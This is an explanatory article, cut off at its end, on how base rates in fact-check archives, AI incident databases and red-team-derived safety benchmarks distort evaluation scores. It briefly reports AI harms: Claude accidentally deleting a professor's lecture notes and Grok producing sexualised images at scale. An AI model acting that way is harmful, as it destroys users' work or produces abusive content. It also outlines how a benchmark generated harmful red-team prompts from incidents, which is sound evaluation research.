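# Base rate distortion in evaluation sets drawn from curated expert archives

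## What is a base rate, and how does it change the meaning of a test score?

A base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases in a population that have the property an observer is looking for. That property is usually a disease in medicine, and a falsehood or a harm in tests of AI honesty and safety. A false claim or harmful item is therefore the "positive" case in those AI tests. Base rate distortion arises when evaluators measure an AI system on a collection with one base rate and then assume the score applies to a setting with a different one.

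Curated archives are collections of cases that experts or editors chose for their interest rather than sampled at random. Fact-checkers publish verdicts on claims they thought worth investigating. Incident databases record occasions when AI systems did damage, and red-team logs hold the prompts that testers, acting as attackers, used to try to make a model misbehave. Evaluators like this material because the expensive labelling is already done. But they usually want to know about a target distribution, which is the population of claims, prompts or conversations that the system will handle in use. Falsehoods and attacks tend to be much rarer there.

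Suppose developers test a fact-checking model, which labels claims true or false, on an archive in which nine claims in ten are false. (This figure is invented, but real fact-check archives do contain mostly false claims.) A publisher then runs the model on ordinary claims, of which one in twenty is false. Even if the model correctly labels the same share of false claims and the same share of true claims as it did in the archive, its scores will change, some of them drastically.

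### The worked example

Suppose the model labels 90% of false claims as false and 80% of true claims as true. The first rate is its sensitivity and the second is its specificity. The model wrongly flags the other 20% of true claims as false. Machine-learning papers often call sensitivity "recall" and call the 20% the "false positive rate". Each rate is calculated from one class of claims, so neither depends on how many claims of the other class are in the set.

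An editor looking at a flagged claim wants to know how likely it is to be false. This is the model's precision, the share of the claims it labels false that really are false. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The model's results for every 1,000 claims are as follows.

| | Archive (90% false) | Ordinary claims (5% false) |
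|---|---|---|
| False claims present | 900 | 50 |
| False claims the model flags | 810 | 45 |
| True claims the model flags | 20 | 190 |
| Precision | 97.6% | 19.1% |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 80.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The editor can accept a flag in the archive almost without checking it, but in the stream, four out of five flagged claims are true. This happens even though the model is no worse, because the stream has 950 true claims it could wrongly flag, compared with 100 in the archive.

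Bayes' theorem, the rule for getting from the probability of a flag given a false claim to the probability of a false claim given a flag, yields the precision at any base rate. Write π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The probability that a claim is false and the model flags it is π × Se. The probability that a claim is true and the model flags it anyway is (1 − π) × (1 − Sp). These two cases make up all the flags, so:

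precision = π × Se / [π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)]

For the archive this is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.02), and for the stream 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19). The same theorem is easier to use in odds form. A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by Se / (1 − Sp), here 4.5, wherever the claim comes from. In the archive, the odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to 40.5 to 1. In the stream, they start at 1 to 19 and rise to 4.5 to 19, so a flagged claim is still more likely true than false.

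Accuracy follows a simpler rule:

accuracy = π × Se + (1 − π) × Sp

Accuracy changes in a straight line with the share of false claims, from the specificity when no claim is false to the sensitivity when every claim is. Researchers who study lie detection call this the Park–Levine model. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine states it as accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies, and concludes that accuracy findings do not generalise from one base rate to another. People mostly believe what others tell them, so they are right more often about truths than about lies and score better as honest messages become more common. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the mix of truths and lies in three experiments and found the linear effect in all of them.

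An AI judge's accuracy can rise or fall as the share of lies in a test set grows. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, judge whether people were lying. It correctly identified 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths, according to a news report, TUN's *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI in Detecting Human Deception*. At those rates, it would score 79% on a set that is 90% lies and 23% on a set that is 5% lies. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports the opposite lean in o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1, which did well on truths and poorly on deception. Those models would look worse on an archive full of falsehoods than in ordinary use.

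### Which scores survive a change of base rate

In the archive, a rule that labels every claim false has an accuracy of 90%, one point higher than the fact-checking model's. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip's. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that measure for choosing among AI judges for this sort of reason, since accuracy and precision both change with the make-up of the labelled set. But balanced accuracy doesn't measure how often a judge's flags are right in a given setting. The model's balanced accuracy is 85% in both columns of the table, even though the editor's experience of the two is very different.

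The choice of base rate can also reverse a ranking. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models check bibliographic references, using a development set where 54% of the entries were fabricated or wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% and wrongly flagged 5.0%. At the set's own base rate, Claude's accuracy is about 88% and Gemini's about 69%. If 2% of references were bad instead, Claude's accuracy would be 85% and Gemini's 94%, and a checker that never flagged anything would beat both with 98%. Gemini's precision would fall from about 92% to about 16%, and Claude's would fall to 11%. Claude has the higher balanced accuracy at every base rate, but a conference with only a few people to review flags might reasonably prefer Gemini. Kim and colleagues treat the false positive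 rate as the limit on deployment, because a human has to review each flag.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) tested whether measured precision follows these calculations. It examined a detector that looks for official economic news releases by scanning stock-index futures prices for sudden moves, and it used official calendars to check which detections were real. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, where every candidate was a real release, precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of each month, where 82% of candidates were real, it was 91%. On a broad run of business days, where about 10% were real, it was 18.3%. Averaging the two high figures would have predicted 95.5% for the business days, while Bayes' theorem predicted 17.7%. The detector's sensitivity was also lower in the other two pools, at about two thirds compared with 90% on the Fed's dates, but the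 base rate explains most of the drop in precision on business days. Even with 90% sensitivity, the formula would have given only about 23% for those days.

Huang and colleagues also note that when nearly every case is positive, precision is close to 100% however bad the specificity, so a test on such a set provides almost no information about false alarms. False alarms in the stream come from true claims, but only 100 of the 1,000 claims in the fact-check archive are true, and specificity has to be estimated from those. An observed specificity of 80% is then compatible with an actual specificity of roughly 72% to 88%. At a base rate of 5%, precision would be between 14% and 28%.

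### Judging cases and answering prompts

In all these examples, the AI system is a judge or detector that sorts cases, and evaluators compare its labels with the correct ones. In many honesty and safety tests, the model instead answers prompts, and evaluators report a failure rate, which is the share of prompts in a stated set on which it misbehaves or states a falsehood. Sensitivity and specificity do not apply to the answering model because it does not sort cases.

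The mix of cases matters just as much, for a different reason. The failure rate on a set is the average of the failure rates on each kind of prompt, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a model fails on 5% of provocative prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones. Its failure rate would be 5% on a test set of only provocative prompts, but about 0.06% in traffic where one prompt in a hundred is provocative.

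Gaps of this size occur in published results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content on 5.2% of challenging prompts in that category. OpenAI also forecast a rate of 0.07% from a deployment simulation, in which the new model writes replies to a sample of past real conversations. The two rates have different denominators, so they don't contradict each other. The higher rate is a share of difficult conversations about sexual content, while the lower is a share of conversations of all kinds, most of which presumably have nothing to do with sex.

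Judging comes back in through a side door, because something has to decide whether each answer was a failure, and usually that is another model. Collot and colleagues accordingly keep apart the set of prompts that tests the answering model and the set of labelled answers that tests its judge. They also give the relation between the true failure rate x and the rate y that the judge will report:

y = Se × x + (1 − Sp) × (1 − x)

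If the true failure rate is 0.07%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity will flag about 1.1% of answers as failures, and about 94% of those flags will be false alarms. On a set where 5% of answers are bad, the same judge would flag 5.5%, which is nearly right. OpenAI warns in its card that its automatic labels may lack precision for rare behaviours. Comparisons between two models are more reliable than absolute rates, because the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.89. This assumes the judge has the same error rates on both models' answers.

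### How an archive can differ from its target

The worked example changed only the share of false claims. Statisticians call this label shift, which means that the proportions of the classes change but the mix of cases within each class does not. It would happen if a fact-checking desk chose claims to investigate at random, then published every false verdict and a random tenth of the true ones. The share of false claims in the archive would be far too high, but the claims in each class would be typical of that class. Sensitivity and specificity would therefore carry over to the target, and anyone who knew the target's base rate could calculate the rest with the formulas above.

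Desks do not pick claims at random, though. Suppose the desk prefers lurid rumours, while most everyday falsehoods are small slips in otherwise sound sentences. A model might catch 90% of the rumours and 60% of the slips. This is a spectrum effect, a change in sensitivity or specificity that occurs because the cases within a class are easier, harder or of another kind. The term comes from medicine, where sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the patients examined, as *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write that a test developed where disease is common usually has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. If fact-checking followed that pattern and the model's sensitivity and specificity became, say, 75%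 and 90%, its precision on ordinary claims would be 28%, so the 19% calculated from the archive's rates would be too low. Whether fact-checking does follow that pattern has to be tested. An archive that favours hard cases could make the precision estimate too high or too low, and in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) one automatic scorer had a precision of 67% on hard cases and 96% in a small representative sample.

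Selection on the outcome means choosing test cases because a model has already failed on them. OpenAI builds its challenging prompts around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) calls these prompts production data, "albeit adversarially selected". For factual errors, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that error rates on such cases should be much higher than in production. Selection raises the recorded failure rate even when the chosen cases are no harder than the rest. If a model fails at random on 2% of 10,000 equally hard questions, a test set made up of those 200 failures has a recorded failure rate of 100%, but the same model would fail on only about four of them if it tried again.

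### Naming the target

"Deployment" can refer to several populations. For the fact-checking model, it could mean every claim that people post, the same claims weighted by how many people read them, or only the claims that readers report as suspicious. If 30% of reported claims are false, the model's precision is 66% on reported claims and 19% on all posted claims, even though its two rates are unchanged. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* notes that even the usual definition of sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, does not specify which people.

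AI developers face the same choice. The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol concern ChatGPT conversations without images or audio, from users who let OpenAI use their data, and OpenAI says that its results on coding agents inside the company are not a direct measure of safety outside it. The US standards institute NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) goes further and requires the test inputs behind any safety claim to represent the deployment distribution, while *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calibrating benchmark rates against real-world prevalence. To do either, an evaluator must first specify whose conversations the distribution covers, over what period, and whether each claim counts once or once per reader.

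## Why do fact-check archives hold so few true claims?

Fact-checkers rarely pick claims at random. They look for claims that might be false, investigate the ones that seem to matter, and often publish only if they find something wrong. This makes sense for an organisation that wants to correct errors, but it leaves few true claims in the archive. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, found that 39 fact-checking organisations had rated only 8% of their claims true.

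### How a claim enters an archive

Fact-checkers begin by monitoring the media for claims. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, has one member of staff follow senior politicians through the morning's broadcast interviews while others search newspapers, websites and social media. Its software tools, which more than 40 organisations use, split broadcasts, podcasts, news sites and social media pages into sentences, and process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Users choose which sources to monitor, so these sentences are not a random sample of what people say.

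The claim must then be checkable. A language model sorts the sentences by type and removes those nobody can verify, such as predictions, which reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Staff also discard opinions. Other software searches for repeats of claims the organisation has already checked, so past choices affect what staff notice next. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from AI tools, warns that claim-detection software may magnify existing biases in selection or introduce new ones.

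Fact-checkers choose claims partly because they seem doubtful, and this favours false claims over true ones. Requiring a claim to be checkable need not have that effect. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) lists the five questions that the American site PolitiFact asks about a statement: whether it contains a verifiable fact, whether it seems misleading or sounds wrong, whether it is significant, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. The second and last questions are about doubt. Full Fact also checks posts for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Full Fact's *How we fact check* describes these posts as content that Meta thinks might be misleading and harmful, so somebody has doubted the claim before a fact-checker sees it.

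Full Fact also weighs prominence, and would usually choose an incorrect claim by the Prime Minister on national radio over one by a local councillor on local radio. Its staff consider how often people repeat a claim, how much harm it might do, whether they could get it corrected, and how wrong it is. They can judge how wrong a claim is only once they have some idea of the verdict.

Fact-checkers drop some investigations that are inconclusive or find no misinformation, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a report by Full Fact and the University of Westminster. Published work is therefore biased towards false claims and clear-cut cases. Markowitz and colleagues report that FactCheck.org typically stops checking when a claim appears to be true, and that the *Washington Post*'s database of Donald Trump's statements as president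 left out the true ones by design.

Researchers who turn archives into datasets may filter them again. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) surveyed images and videos in nearly 136,000 fact checks for *AMMEBA*, a study led by Google. They told their raters to set aside any claim that the fact check did not call false or misleading. Researchers cannot measure a detector's specificity on the remaining claims, because none of them is true.

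The effects of these filters multiply. To use invented figures, suppose that 5% of checkable claims are false, that staff are 20 times as likely to investigate a false claim as a true one, and that they are then 10 times as likely to publish the result when the claim is false as when it is true. The odds that a claim is false start at 1 to 19 and rise to 200 to 19, so 91% of the published claims are false. Two preferences that are each easy to defend can produce such an archive without anyone at the organisation wanting it.

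### How rare true verdicts are

Wack and Warren took their 8% from FACTors, a dataset of English-language fact checks from members of two professional networks. It includes 115,952 claims with a verdict of true, partially true, false or misleading. Adding the verdict "mostly true" raises the share to 11%. But most organisations publish a smaller share of true verdicts. Among the 26 with at least 500 checks, the median was 1.1%, so an evaluator who took 1,000 claims from an organisation at the median would get about 11 true ones, far too few to estimate how often a model wrongly flags true claims.

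True verdicts have also become rarer, falling from 13% of all verdicts between 2015 and 2018 to 5% between 2022 and 2024. Organisations that started fact-checking after 2018 probably explain only a small part of this fall, because the share also fell to 7% among those already active by then.

To see how often people doubt true claims, Wack and Warren studied posts on X, where users can reply to a post to ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether it is true. They searched for phrases such as "is this true" and collected a 10% random sample of these requests from January and February 2026. After they removed deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 questioned posts remained. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of these posts and judged 51.4% of that group true.

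Those verdicts come from an AI model, so the figure depends on how reliable Grok is. Wack and Warren had a second model, Perplexity's Sonar, check a sample using web searches. It agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. If Sonar is right whenever the two disagree, the share of true claims can be corrected. Counting each request separately, Grok said "true" 46.9% of the time, which gives:

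0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × 0.202 = 0.502

The errors nearly cancel, so the estimate stays close to half, but two models can make the same mistakes. Wack and Warren also cite earlier work in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on only 57.9% of 188 posts, though the fact-checkers agreed with one another on just 59.3%. Grok also gave a mixed answer or declined to judge on 22% of the posts it answered. The result therefore can't be more precise than "about half." Jokes and taunts don't affect it much, since the share rose only slightly, to 53.2%, when Wack and Warren kept only the requests that seemed sincere.

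In Community Notes, volunteers on X write notes on posts and rate each other's notes. They wrote notes on 15.6% of the same questioned posts, and 27.3% of those notes said that the post was not misleading. X displayed none of these 2,981 notes, because its rules allow it to show only notes that call a post misleading. A test set built from displayed notes would therefore contain no posts that volunteers had verified as true.

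*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives separate figures for two well-known American sites, counting "mostly true" as true. The table shows these beside Wack and Warren's figures.

| Source of verdicts | Who chooses the claims | Share rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 39 fact-checking organisations | Mostly editors | 8% (11% with "mostly true") |
| PolitiFact | Editors | 11% (with "mostly true") |
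| Community Notes on questioned posts | Volunteers | 27% |
| Snopes | Editors, guided by reader interest | 29% (with "mostly true") |
| Grok requests | Users | 51% |
| Wisconsin Watch | Readers, through their questions | 74% |

Wisconsin Watch, a local news organisation that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, is the one outlier among the professional fact-checkers in how often it finds claims true. True verdicts are generally more common where the public has more say over what gets checked, as one would expect if editors leave out true claims by choosing ones they suspect are false. Wack and Warren caution that their comparison cannot establish which selection criteria explain the difference. Reader involvement also does not guarantee true verdicts, since the *Washington Post* takes suggestions from readers and still recorded only falsehoods in its Trump database.

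### Do fact-checkers choose the same claims?

Markowitz and colleagues took 513 statements from Trump's presidency that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, and found 77.4% of them in the *Washington Post*'s database. But that database was unusual, because the newspaper was trying to log every false or misleading statement Trump made, and it logged 30,573. When the researchers searched other sites for a random 100 of PolitiFact's checks, they found only 21 on FactCheck.org and eight on Snopes. Lee and colleagues compared much larger archives from 2016 to 2022 and found that only 6.4% of Snopes's 11,639 claims had a match at PolitiFact.

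When two sites do check the same claim, they nearly always agree. Markowitz and colleagues found no disagreement about truth among the claims that PolitiFact shared with Snopes or FactCheck.org. Lee and colleagues found different ratings for about 30% of matching claims, but only one of the 749 matches was a real contradiction. They attributed almost all of the differences to rating scales, wording or focus, and timing.

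Even careful selection could produce the small overlap between archives, because there are far more claims than anyone can check and the sites cover different subjects. The overlap does mean that an archive's labels are more dependable than its selection of claims. A second fact-checker would probably confirm the verdicts but would have chosen mostly different claims, and a model might score differently on them. Merging several archives would add variety but would not restore the true claims that most of them leave out.

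Prominence predicts whose claims get checked. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of the US Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the many it never checked. A fifth of the members received 90% of the checks. Members averaged 0.38 checks per year, and party leaders received about two more than other members after the researchers adjusted for media coverage, social media activity, the quality of what members posted and other factors. Republicans received an estimated 0.03 more than Democrats (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.16), so there was no sign that party mattered.

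In *Why Us and not Them?*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) study PolitiFact's output between 2009 and 2013. The site checked about 2,200 Republican statements and rated 69% of them half true or worse, compared with 56% of about 1,200 Democratic statements. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois also built a mathematical model of a fact-checker who only wants to catch falsehoods. In the model, the checker concentrates on whichever politician lies more, the scrutiny makes that politician lie less, and both sides end up with the same share of false statements. PolitiFact's shares were unequal, so they conclude that it does not fit the model of an impartial checker. The pattern could come from a strong bias in favour of Democrats or, more surprisingly, from a mild preference for catching Democrats out.

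Greene and colleagues have the better evidence on whether party affects who gets checked, because they include politicians with no checks and adjust for prominence. The earlier counts do neither and cover the 2012 Republican presidential primaries, which had no serious Democratic counterpart. The charge of bias also depends on the model's assumption about how politicians respond to scrutiny. Still, Greene and colleagues studied only the number of checks on members of Congress, so they cannot rule out bias in other years or in the ratings. An evaluator has reason to worry about prominence whichever side is right about party. Greene and colleagues warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may poorly judge the kinds of claims that less prominent politicians make.

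### Which claims should an archive be compared with?

How distorted an archive is depends on the target distribution, and there are at least three candidates. One is claims in circulation, where every post or statement counts once. Measuring its base rate requires checking a random sample of posts, including the uninteresting ones. Dufour and colleagues mention a study that did this for political images on Facebook and found misinformation in a large share of them, but political images are not typical of everything people post.

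Another candidate is the claims people see, counted once per viewer. Archives are not weighted this way, since a fact-checker may write up a viral rumour only once. RJI, an American journalism institute, reports that fact-checkers spend less time on repeats of claims they have already checked. To estimate the base rate among claims people see, researchers would have to sample posts in proportion to their views.

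Wack and Warren had no view counts, so they used likes as a rough substitute. Weighting the questioned posts by likes barely changed the share that Grok judged true, from 51.4% to 50.7%. Popular posts were slightly less likely to be judged true, at 49.1% for the fifth with the most likes and 54.9% for the fifth with the fewest. But somebody had questioned all of these posts, and most posts are never questioned, so the true share among everything people see could be very different.

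The third candidate is claims people ask about, which are the natural target for a chatbot that checks facts on request. In *What do people want to fact-check?*, Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026) recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and asked them to submit statements they were unsure about to an AI fact-checker. After an attention test, 457 people and 2,473 claims remained. A language model used evidence from the web to score each claim from 0 (false or unsupported) to 1 (true or well supported), and the mean was 0.58. This suggests that the claims people ask about are far less one-sided than those in an archive, although the mean is not the percentage of true claims, because the model also gave middling scores to claims with mixed evidence.

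The questions also differed in kind from archived claims. The researchers classified 21.4% as unverifiable, including moral judgements and speculative predictions. Fact-checkers filter these out at the start, so a test set drawn from their archives cannot test whether a model recognises a question that has no factual answer. Only 18.6% of the claims were about politics and government, while 22.3% were about science and technology. The sample has weaknesses because the participants were paid to come up with doubts and a single language model did all the classifying with no human check. Grok requests are more natural, since users made them when a real post puzzled or annoyed them, but they come from one platform.

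Ghafouri and colleagues found large differences between their claims and those in FEVER, a widely used test set for automated fact-checking. FEVER's claims had a mean score of 0.38, 96% were directly verifiable, and 63% were about entertainment and similar topics. These figures are sometimes relevant to choosing a benchmark, but they are not evidence about archives, because FEVER's creators wrote its claims from Wikipedia articles and made false ones by altering true ones. No editor selected the claims for being newsworthy or doubtful, and the creators chose what share would be false.

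The size of the distortion depends heavily on the choice of target. If every claim that fact-checkers did not rate true counts as false, the odds of falsehood in the 39 organisations' archives are 92 to 8. That is about 12 times the odds among the posts that Grok's users questioned, and about 220 times the odds in a stream where 5% of claims are false. The fact-checking model from the earlier example had a precision of 19% on that stream, but would have 81% on the questioned posts. Both figures assume that the model keeps the same sensitivity and specificity outside the archive, which is a separate question.

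### Are fact checks a fair sample of false claims?

Dufour and colleagues accept that their data cover only claims that someone fact-checked. Citing fact-checkers' experience and diligence, they still regard fact checks as "a reasonable sampling of misinformation claims made online", and add that the claims are "at least somewhat in proportion to their impact or harm". Since they excluded claims that fact-checkers did not find false, their argument supports using an archive's mix of falsehoods but not its ratio of false claims to true ones.

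Full Fact does weigh harm when it chooses claims, and a falsehood from a prominent politician reaches more people than one from an obscure politician. But Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 of Full Fact's checks of claims that may have involved AI-generated or altered content, and judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm. Too few people believed the claim in 24 of those cases, the topic was inconsequential in 19, and the claim was only narrowly inaccurate in 17. Full Fact also checks some odd stories. Its *Why we fact check what we fact check* (2024) gives the example of a rumour that the supermarket Tesco was selling carrots grown in Chernobyl, and explains that some people believe such things.

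This rules out the idea that fact-checkers select only harmful claims, but Dufour and colleagues made a weaker claim. If 41% of checked falsehoods could do harm and only 4% of unchecked ones could, the archive would still heavily over-represent potentially harmful ones. Testing the defence would require harm ratings for unchecked falsehoods, and the British report has none. It does say that fact checks are not a random sample and that this limits how far their results can be generalised. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact is an author of both studies.

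The AMMEBA data contain evidence that fact-checkers' attention can change independently of harm. Dufour and colleagues calculated a "Hype Index", the average number of fact checks per image, for different kinds of manipulation. It rose sharply for AI-generated images in early 2023, around the time a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and soon fell back to about the level for other manipulated images. They removed duplicate images before estimating trends, which stops one famous fake from counting many times but cannot restore the images that fact-checkers passed over while they were checking it. Dufour and colleagues think that AI images rose in their data partly because there were more of them and partly because they got more attention. Either or both of these causes could also explain the change in Full Fact's more recent output, in which confirmed or suspected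 AI content grew from 8% of fact checks to 24% in about a year.

The low overlap between archives also counts against the defence. If every organisation sampled falsehoods in proportion to harm, most archives should contain the most harmful ones. Snopes and PolitiFact overlap little partly because their subjects differ, but FactCheck.org, like PolitiFact, covers national politics and had only 21 of PolitiFact's 100 claims.

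Fact-checkers may come closer to selecting claims by harm in future. In *Fact-checking what matters*, Cunliffe-Jones (2026) describes a procedure in which they judge whether a claim creates a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people have the means and motive to act on it. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the procedure since 2024. Cunliffe-Jones wants outside experts to review how consistently they apply it, and independent researchers to compare its predictions with what happens. An archive built this way might represent harmful falsehoods better, but it would contain even fewer true claims.

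## What do incident databases and red-team logs leave out?

Fact-check archives contain few true claims, but AI incident databases contain no uneventful uses of AI at all, because they record only cases where something went wrong or nearly did. Red-team logs can include failed attacks, but people often delete these when they turn the logs into test sets. An evaluator can learn from either source that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The recorded failures may also differ from those nobody recorded.

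### From a harm to a database entry

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in a copy downloaded in March 2025. The reports come mainly from news and trade media, so someone usually has to notice a harm and a publication has to cover it before it becomes an entry.

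An incident enters a database only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to AI. That is easy when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. But a person who believes a chatbot's false answer may never find out that it was false, so the failures that honesty tests look for are among the least likely to be noticed. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, add that some harms are spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them. Even when the harm is obvious, it can be impossible to tell whether it would have happened without the AI system.

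A journalist must then think the event worth reporting. US law requires airlines to report accidents, but no comparable general rule covered AI when the database began. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, the entries are therefore incidents notorious enough to reach the popular or research press, and should be treated as representative of "public incidents" rather than of all known ones. The European Union and California now require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones, according to Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*.

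Whether an incident makes the news can depend on who the victim is. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news tracker, listed a case in which Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleted a University of Chicago law professor's lecture notes for a year, which he later recovered. Other users presumably lose files in the same way without making the news.

Next, someone has to submit the story. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Richards and colleagues found that most contributors had submitted a single report while a handful had submitted hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors. The collection therefore depends heavily on what a few people happen to read. A research assistant gathered the first entries by starting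 from links that two earlier collectors had assembled, searching Google for related terms, and opening promising results from the first three pages.

Finally, editors decide whether to accept the report and whether it describes a new incident. The AI Incident Database normally adds later reports of the same event to the existing incident. This prevents double counting, but one entry can then stand for one crash or for harm to thousands of people. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, has one entry, though Paeth and colleagues note that each family's case could count as its own incident. They also point out that a popular chatbot can mislead thousands of users even if it rarely states falsehoods. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around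 the start of 2026, all of which a database could reasonably file under one entry.

The number of reports attached to an incident does not measure its size either. That number ranged from 1 to 58 in the copy of the database that Richards and colleagues studied. Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the database's founding paper, observes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational, and a reader can't tell which from the count alone.

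### Why a count of incidents gives no rate

Setting aside harms that share an entry, the number of incidents in a database is roughly a product of three quantities:

incidents recorded = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

An evaluator usually wants to know the harm per use, but an incident database gives only the number of recorded incidents, which also depends on the number of uses and the share of incidents reported. Suppose recorded incidents rise by 50% in a year. Uses might have tripled while the harm per use halved, in which case the technology has become safer. Or uses and harm per use might have stayed the same while journalists and submitters caught 50% more incidents. Aviation statistics can account for changes in use because they include a count of travel. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970, but its own records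 have no equivalent of the passenger mile.

The 50% figure is realistic, since Booth reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Atherton attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, write that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 because of a limitation in data collection, not a real decline in incidents. Unless editors have since filled the gap, growth measured from 2022 starts from too low a base.

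Chen and colleagues, business students at George Washington University, grouped the AI Incident Database's press reports by subject. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent between 2015 and 2018. Coverage of self-driving cars then kept growing while coverage of robots fell sharply, and in 2023 reports about ChatGPT surged. They suggest the decline in robot stories may reflect a shift in journalists' interest, and they conclude that nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from the database. In a roundup of incidents from early 2026, the database's editors similarly explain that deepfake scams are prominent in its intake because they are prominent in the news (AI Incident Database, 2026).

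The OECD's monitor relies less on volunteers, but it also starts from the news. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The page puts the average number accepted at about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. If only 10 of the 1,000 events were genuine and the models wrongly accepted 1% of the rest, about half of the accepted events would be errors. The models check individual articles as well as event summaries, which should reduce such errors.

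By November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, but many of these describe no actual harm. Recent entries included Norway's restrictions on new data centres and a forecast of job losses in Germany.

The OECD does offer a denominator, the volume of AI news. According to its monitor, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by AI news corrects for growing interest in AI, but it doesn't produce a rate of harm, because the share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about product launches and stock prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some have a growing share of the coverage, some a declining share, and others an intermittent one. Harm from a theme with a declining share could still be increasing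 every year if other themes are attracting attention faster.

Compulsory reporting would raise the share of harms recorded, but nobody could calculate a rate unless developers also disclosed how much people use their systems. Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even then, because companies may not log the relevant details or may lose them. Atherton still regards news as one of the best public sources on AI's harms. He is probably right when the aim is to find out which kinds of harm occur, since one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm occurs.

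### How incidents become test prompts

Incident reports describe what happened but rarely include what a user typed, so anyone who wants to test a language model on an incident has to make up the prompt. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) automated this step for 1,768 safety prompts, drawing on the AIAAIC repository. This collection of AI incidents and controversies, like the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news and trade media.

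A language model first proposes categories of harm, such as impersonating someone to obtain information. The software then looks up related incidents in AIAAIC and sample attacks from older red-team collections. For the impersonation category, one incident was a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice to get a $243,000 transfer. The model draws on this material to write new requests, which must be short and direct, like a real user's message. The finished set includes 830 prompts from this process and 938 variants that change a prompt's wording or framing but keep its harmful intent.

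Two rounds of selection follow. Three small models answer each batch of candidates, and their results steer the next batch away from prompts that are trivially easy or uniformly hard. A larger panel then answers all 4,656 candidates. Deniz and colleagues score each one partly by its difficulty, which is the share of models that fail, and partly by its "separability":

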